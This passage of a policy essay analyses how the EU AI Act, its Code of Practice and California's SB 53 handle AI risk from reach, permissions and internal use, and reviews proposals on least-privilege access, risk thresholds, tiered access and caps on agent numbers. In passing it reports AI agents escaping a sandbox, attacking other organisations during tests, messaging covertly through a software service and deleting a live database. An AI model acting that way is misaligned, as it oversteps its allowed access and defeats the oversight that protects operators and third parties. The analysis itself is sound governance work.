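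Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, read the Act narrowly and criticise it for that. They argue that the broader criteria in Annex XIII remain tied to a definition that covers only the most advanced models. The Act may therefore miss smaller systems that are deeply embedded in critical infrastructure, while covering large models that hardly anyone relies on. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when a leading model causes it. They point out that research on systemic risk in finance has concentrated on how institutions affect one another rather than on the properties of each institution.

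The narrow reading seems stronger for a model with modest capabilities, because the definition is in the binding text. Reach could still decide a borderline case, where a model is nearly as capable as the leading ones and the Commission needs a further reason to designate it. No court appears to have ruled on the question. The Commission can amend the criteria in Annex XIII without a new law, but it cannot change the definition of systemic risk that way.

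### A modest model with millions of users

Suppose a company sells a mid-sized model for office work. It scores well below the leading models on benchmarks, but 12,000 businesses and 8 million people in the EU have registered to use it. It can read and send email, edit accounts and make payments.

| Criterion | The model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (Article 51) | 3 × 10^24 operations | No presumption of high-impact capabilities |
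| Size, data and compute (points a to c) | Modest | Against designation |
| Inputs and outputs (point d) | Text and images | Little either way |
| Benchmarks (point e) | Well below the leaders | Against |
| Autonomy (point e) | Works alone for about an hour | Weakly in favour |
| Scalability (point e) | Cheap to run in thousands of copies | In favour |
| Tools (point e) | Email, accounts and payments | In favour |
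| Reach (point f) | 12,000 business users | High market impact presumed |
| End-users (point g) | 8 million | In favour, but the Act sets no weight |

The model would not enter the category automatically. The Commission could try to designate it for its impact, and the company would reply that the model's risks are not specific to high-impact capabilities. The company would probably win on the narrow reading.

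If all the customers stopped approving payments and let the model send them on its own, the expected harm could rise many times over, but no criterion would clearly change. The model would have the same tools and the same number of users. Annex XIII has no criterion for permissions, or for how much of a model's work people check. "Level of autonomy" comes closest, but the annex lists it among the things to evaluate in the model itself.

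The Act regulates some uses directly, through a separate category of "high-risk" AI systems. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to an aircraft, and a general-purpose model with systemic risk to a jet engine that could go into many machines. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, but sending a company's payments is not obviously on it. The EU has postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027.

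### What the Code of Practice adds

In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic has signed it. The Code's safety and security chapter, which is for providers of models with systemic risk, covers use and access in more detail than the Act. It requires signatories to consider three kinds of sources when they identify risks.

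| Source of risk | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive hacking, long-term planning, using tools |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent, harmful resistance to having its goals changed, colluding with other AI systems |
| Affordances and context | Access to tools and computing power, running in parallel, the level of human oversight, the numbers of business users and end-users, interactions with other AI systems |

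This covers nearly every factor in the formula for expected harm, and the level of human oversight is close to delegation. Under the Code, signatories should also test a model with tools and software like those it will have when deployed. They must update their report on a model if its affordances or use change enough to undermine their case that the risk is acceptable. Giving an existing model more tools could therefore require a new assessment. By contrast, under Anthropic's policy the public might not hear of such a change until the next Risk Report.

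However, a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable mainly through "risk tiers", which it must define in terms of capabilities and may also define in terms of propensities or risk estimates. A company can therefore list wide use as a source of danger and still set tiers that a model would never reach through wide use alone.

The chapter also applies only to models already in the systemic-risk category. The office model in the example might score badly on several of the Code's sources of risk, but nobody would have to examine them if its capabilities were too modest to put it in that category.

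### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation based on reach or tools. Its publicly known enforcement steps have mostly been requests for information.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their obligations. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko* reports that about ten companies with the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and companies in China, received the requests about safety. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European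 Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

The requests partly concern access and use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that they covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. They also covered outside testing and how companies monitor the use of their models.

On 9 October the European Commission convened the scientific panel for a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents had happened, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had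 reported incidents but the Commission had learned of some from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her saying that formal investigations are possible.

The Act may not apply to the incidents that prompted these questions. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exempts the companies' tests. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was an internal one, so the exemption could apply to it. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and the Commission might argue that a test becomes real-world testing when the agents break into another company, although nobody at OpenAI had intended to test them there.

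### Internal use under California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly than the AI Act. Both laws use a training compute threshold, but SB 53's is 10^26 operations, ten times higher. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed this threshold.

These companies must publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their own models internally. The framework must cover the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The companies must also send California's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

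Extensive internal use therefore triggers requirements under SB 53 even if a model has no customers. The law resembles Anthropic's usage threshold in this respect, but it does not define "extensively". Companies also choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the public does not automatically see the summaries.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, so this part of the law would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The office model in the example would be outside SB 53 altogether, because its training used only about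 3% of the required compute.

### What user counts leave out

A count of users measures how many people or companies a model could affect, but gives little information about what it can do to each of them. Under Annex XIII, a firm that uses a model to edit its letters and a bank that lets the model send payments each count as one business user. A firm that registered but doesn't use its account also counts as one.

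Suppose one model drafts 100 letters a day for each of 10,000 firms, and someone reads every draft. Another sends 50,000 payments a day for each of 20 banks, without review. Both do a million tasks a day. The drafts are low-risk and the payments are consequential, so the second model is probably more dangerous, but only the first is presumed to have a high market impact under the Act.

The internal OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face had no registered outside users, and Claude Mythos Preview had few customers when Anthropic judged it the riskiest model it had released. In both cases, the danger came from what agents could reach inside or through the company, so even a very low threshold for the number of customers would have missed most of it.

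The best argument for counting users is that regulators can do it. Permissions and delegation differ from customer to customer, and Virkkunen complained that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a user threshold, imposing stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users. This threshold does not depend on how capable the model is. On 31 August the Commission designated ChatGPT under that law, making it the first AI chatbot on the list (The Straits Times, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026).

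Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does. That is plausible for illegal content or damage to public debate, because each extra reader is another person the content may harm. The harm from an AI agent depends much more on its permissions. ChatGPT's designation also concerns its search function, not what agents do with a customer's accounts.

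Reach is more informative about correlated failure. If a model has a hidden flaw or its provider sends out a faulty update, the number of customers limits how many firms can be affected at once. But a regulator can't judge from that number alone how serious the harm would be, such as whether firms would have to correct invoices or try to recover their money.

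## Proposals to restrict access or to set thresholds on risk itself

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that regulators and companies decide what an AI system may access in each deployment, rather than count the model's customers.

Loss of control means, roughly, that people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. All 12 estimates were above about $1.4 billion, a cut-off they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. They call smaller events "deviations", such as the Replit agent's deletion of a live database. The Playbook covers the larger events, up to human extinction.

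### Objections to capability thresholds

Stix and colleagues think a framework based on capabilities would be ideal, but they don't think anyone knows enough to write one yet. Researchers don't agree on which capabilities an AI system would need to cause loss of control. For example, the International AI Safety Report and the EU's Code of Practice both list deception, but according to the Playbook, only the Report lists persuasion and hacking. Researchers also disagree about what some capabilities consist of, such as whether a model that can survive and spread without human help must be able to copy itself to be dangerous.

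They also do not know where to set the thresholds. At the time, Anthropic's threshold depended on whether a model could do a junior researcher's job, and Google DeepMind's depended on whether AI had already substantially accelerated AI development. Neither company defined its threshold in terms of loss of control.

Separate thresholds also don't account for how capabilities combine. For example, a developer might set thresholds of 50 per cent on a test of hacking and on a test of hiding from monitors. A model that scores 60 per cent on hacking and zero on hiding would cross the first threshold, even though it could never complete an attack unnoticed. A model that scores 40 per cent on both would cross neither, but it could complete an attack unnoticed 16 per cent of the time if the two skills are independent.

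A developer can partly avoid this problem by defining a threshold by a whole outcome instead of a single skill. For example, to reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, a model has to be able to plan and carry out an attack from start to finish. But this works only for outcomes the developer has thought of.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

The Playbook therefore focuses on three things that people can change without settling these questions: an AI system's deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The *deployment context* is the system's task and the setting it works in. A system that transcribes old documents for an army is in a different context from one that helps the same army choose targets. An agent's affordances might let it open a social media site, for instance, while its permissions let it only read posts.

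Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could easily set off further failures before people had time to respond. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research. They would reject AI for a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

One proposal is for the deployer to ask, for every affordance and permission, whether the task needs it, what else it would make possible, and how to narrow it. The deployer should repeat the exercise at set intervals and whenever the risk changes, and should also consider whether the AI system could persuade people to give it more access.

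Capability still matters, since OpenAI's contest-playing model got out of a sandbox that had held earlier models.

### An agent that maintains a company's software

The Playbook's worked example is an assistant that manages an email inbox. Stix and colleagues remove its internet access, which it does not need to answer emails, and its permission to delete messages, since archiving them is enough. They also suggest limiting its attachments to files in one folder, and letting it see when the user is busy but not why.

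The same questions apply to a hypothetical agent that maintains an online shop's software by fixing bugs and updating the outside packages the code relies on. A failure could expose customers' addresses or stop sales, but it would be unlikely to spread far beyond the shop, so the context is not high-stakes. The context would be high-stakes if the agent maintained the code that an AI company uses to train its models.

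| Area | What the job needs | What a broad set-up gives the agent | What the company removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reading the shop's code and proposing changes | Write access to all the company's code | Access to other projects; permission to approve its own changes | Fixes wait for a person |
| Data | A test database with made-up customers | The live database | Live access | Bugs that appear only with real data take longer to find |
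| Releases | Running automated tests | Permission to update the live shop | That permission | A fault at 3 a.m. waits for the engineer on call |
| Internet | Approved sources of packages | Open access | Everything else | The agent can't look up solutions elsewhere |
| Credentials | A temporary key for this project | An engineer's own account | Permanent keys | Someone has to build a system that issues temporary ones |
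| Other agents | None for most fixes | Permission to start more agents | That permission | Large jobs take longer |

The agent could still slip a subtle flaw into the shop's code, because writing code is its job. The main defence is then the person who approves its changes, but reviewing them takes a lot of time. If the agent proposes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, the reviews take ten hours a day.

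Overly broad access seems to be common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs such as testing code) that found excess permissions in 99.8 per cent of them. It also cites a software vendor's analysis, which found that accounts in cloud systems used only 1 per cent of their permissions. Neither figure is specific to AI agents, but a company that installs an agent may well give it an existing account.

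Developers sometimes have no convenient way to give agents less access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes a system for checking the identity of financial customers. The system's tools at first had broad permissions because the access software could not tie a credential to one agent's task. Other developers may not try to limit access. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build agent products, only 8 of 35 participants described limiting which tools their agents could use or how the agents could use them, though others may have done so without mentioning it.

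"The minimum necessary" can also be ambiguous. To restart a failed program, the shop's agent might need permission either to restart any program on one server or to restart that program on every server. Each option allows something the other forbids, so someone still has to judge which is safer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that about 30 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reaches Microsoft 365 data, have more than one minimal set of permissions. The figure is about 3 per cent for the Google tasks the paper examines.

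A company that measures only how many attacks its restrictions stop will miss their drawbacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends also measuring how often restrictions block legitimate work, how much they slow the agent down and how much trouble they cause users.

### Commercial pressure and the state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues doubt that restrictions on access will last. As AI systems improve, companies and governments will gain more by giving them wider permissions, and those that don't may fall behind competitors. The shop's owner, for example, bought the agent to save engineers' time and will be tempted to let it approve its own changes.

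The Playbook predicts that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and access to cause loss of control if it malfunctions. The malfunction could be misalignment or a "pure malfunction", a fault that does not involve wrong aims. The Playbook gives the example of some early GPT models that treated a rare string of letters as the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues argue that solving alignment would not remove the danger, because nobody can prove that such faults will never happen. They consider it highly likely that society will face a loss-of-control threat at some point.

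The argument does not fully support that conclusion. Only certain malfunctions would be dangerous, such as disabling a power grid rather than misreading a word. Whether a dangerous one eventually happens depends on whether the risk falls over time. At a constant 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over a century is 63 per cent. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the chance stays below 2 per cent no matter how many years pass. Stix and colleagues accept that strong safeguards could, at least in theory, prevent a disaster indefinitely.

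A state of vulnerability requires both ability and access. The Playbook therefore gives a reason to worry about access, but little reason to think that a weak model with wide access could cause a catastrophe.

### Risk thresholds

A developer could set a limit on the harm it is prepared to risk, instead of limiting what a model can do or access. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examine how this might work in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. For example, a risk threshold could limit how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

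Other industries already use such limits. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

The unit of a limit of this kind determines whether it accounts for scale. If airlines fly ten times as many hours, they can have ten times as many such failures and still meet the aviation standard. A limit per agent-hour would likewise let total risk grow with the number of agents a company runs, but a limit on the total risk from all its agents in a year would not.

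Suppose a company accepts a 1 per cent chance per year that at least one of its agents will cause a disaster. If it runs one agent, that agent can have a 1 per cent chance. If it runs 10,000 agents that fail independently, each can have only about a one-in-a-million chance. To show this from its record alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the company would need about 3 million agent-years without a disaster, which would take its 10,000 agents 300 years. Flaws shared between agents would make the record even less informative.

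To apply a limit on risk itself, a company would have to estimate that risk using models of how a disaster might happen and expert judgement. Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates still highly unreliable, and a company that wants to release a product has an incentive to produce a low one. However, setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

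Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and then relying mostly on the capability thresholds. A developer would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then work out how capable a model could be, with given safeguards, before it exceeded that level. As with Karnofsky's tripwires, the developer would have to make an assumption about how widely people will use the model.

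### A tiered access model

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose restricting who can obtain a model, rather than what the model can access. Anyone could use deliberately limited models meant for learning. Users of more capable models for research and development would have to meet conditions such as registration, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models. Toh and Jain want regulators or national AI safety institutes to run the scheme.

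They would rate each AI system from 1 to 3 on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its declared use and safety record. The highest rating determines its tier. Any AI system offered for autonomous operation would be in the top tier, so a weak model could face strict conditions because of how people intend to use it. This addresses the main complaint about capability thresholds, but crudely, because the online shop would need vetting to use its maintenance agent even after restricting the agent to code and a test database.

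Toh and Jain express the general rule as

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

X is how widely people may access the system, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). The limit B cannot rise as capability C, autonomy A or the consequences of failure D increase, or fall as the usage and safety rating S improves.

Toh and Jain do not report a test of the scheme or give a formula for B, and they describe the curves in their diagram as "illustrative, not measured". They suggest that B could be the widest access that keeps expected risk within a regulator's tolerance, but setting B this way would require the same unreliable estimates as a risk threshold.

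The scheme also does not limit how many copies an approved organisation runs. OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably pass any vetting, but their models attacked other organisations during tests.

The proposal is more persuasive for models whose weights anyone can download. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed the safety training from an open Llama model for less than $200 in computing costs. Once the weights are public, the developer also cannot limit how many copies people run or what those copies access.

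### Limits on many agents together

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes legal ceilings on how much agency developers may build into an AI system, and compares them to emission standards. A ceiling for each system does not limit how many agents run, just as an exhaust standard for each car does not stop total pollution from rising as people buy more cars.

Some proposals limit the number of agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that platforms cap how many sub-agents run at once, how often they call other software and how many resources they use. The caps are meant to limit the damage if an agent starts others that keep running after it has stopped. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) describes a design for one person's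 network of agents, which can create new agents only within a quota that the owner has approved. The new agents stay in quarantine until someone activates them.

Reid and colleagues also recommend setting a maximum workload for the people who review agents' work. If the agents produce more than that, the company has to slow them down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If the shop has ten reviewers who can each carefully check 20 changes a day, they could supervise five agents that each propose 40. Whether the company reaches the limit depends on both the number of agents and how much work it delegates to them, and applying the limit requires no estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But the company could get round it by classifying more changes as too minor to review. Reid and colleagues suggest checking whether the reviews still work by planting known errors and counting how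 many the reviewers catch.

Modest permissions can also be dangerous in combination. If one agent can read customer records and another can email outsiders, together they could leak the records. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations across a company's agents before deployment. The company could then separate the permissions or require a person's approval. The check would also need to cover indirect connections, since OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a service meant for installing software.

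*RATION* (2026) describes a way to limit an agent's actions over a whole task. The method uses a language model to find limits in the user's request, including limits on the total number of actions or total spending. A limit on total spending would stop an agent from making a thousand payments of $100 each, which a limit of $100 per payment would allow. However, the language model must not add limits the user has not stated.

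These controls work within one task, one owner's network, one company or one platform. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact on the open internet, no central authority governs them all. Each company could stay under its own cap while the total number of agents kept growing.

### Managing access by deployment or by threshold

One response is to use thresholds only for capability and let each organisation manage access for its own deployments. Unlike a regulator, the shop's engineers know which database is live and what the agent does all day. Permissions may also change every week, so a general rule about them could quickly go out of date. Replit separated its test and live databases although no threshold required it to.

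Commercial pressure can also favour narrower access. According to Reid and colleagues, many agents never get past the experimental stage because risk assessors will not approve a system whose possible actions they cannot list. The usual solution is to narrow what the agent can do. The law can also discourage wide access. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* argues that in regulated finance, giving an agent more access than its intended use requires can be a breach even if nothing goes wrong.

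When no auditor is checking, a company that restricts its agents bears all the drawbacks, while outsiders get some of the benefit. Asking users to approve each action may not help much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but people who approve nearly everything may stop reading them carefully.

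Separate reviews also don't account for the total number of copies. If 500 shops each approve five copies of the same agent, 2,500 copies share its hidden flaws, and none of the shops has considered what would happen if all the copies failed together. The developer is better placed to consider this because it can see how many customers use the model.

A usage threshold could determine when a company has to review its agents' permissions again, without dictating what those permissions should be. Stix and colleagues want a new assessment whenever the risk changes, but they do not specify how large the change must be. A company could require one whenever its number of agents doubles, an agent gets write access to a live system, or the share of changes that nobody reviews passes 10 per cent. The numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but the company would have to look at the total before a series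 of small, reasonable approvals had given its agents far more access than anyone intended.
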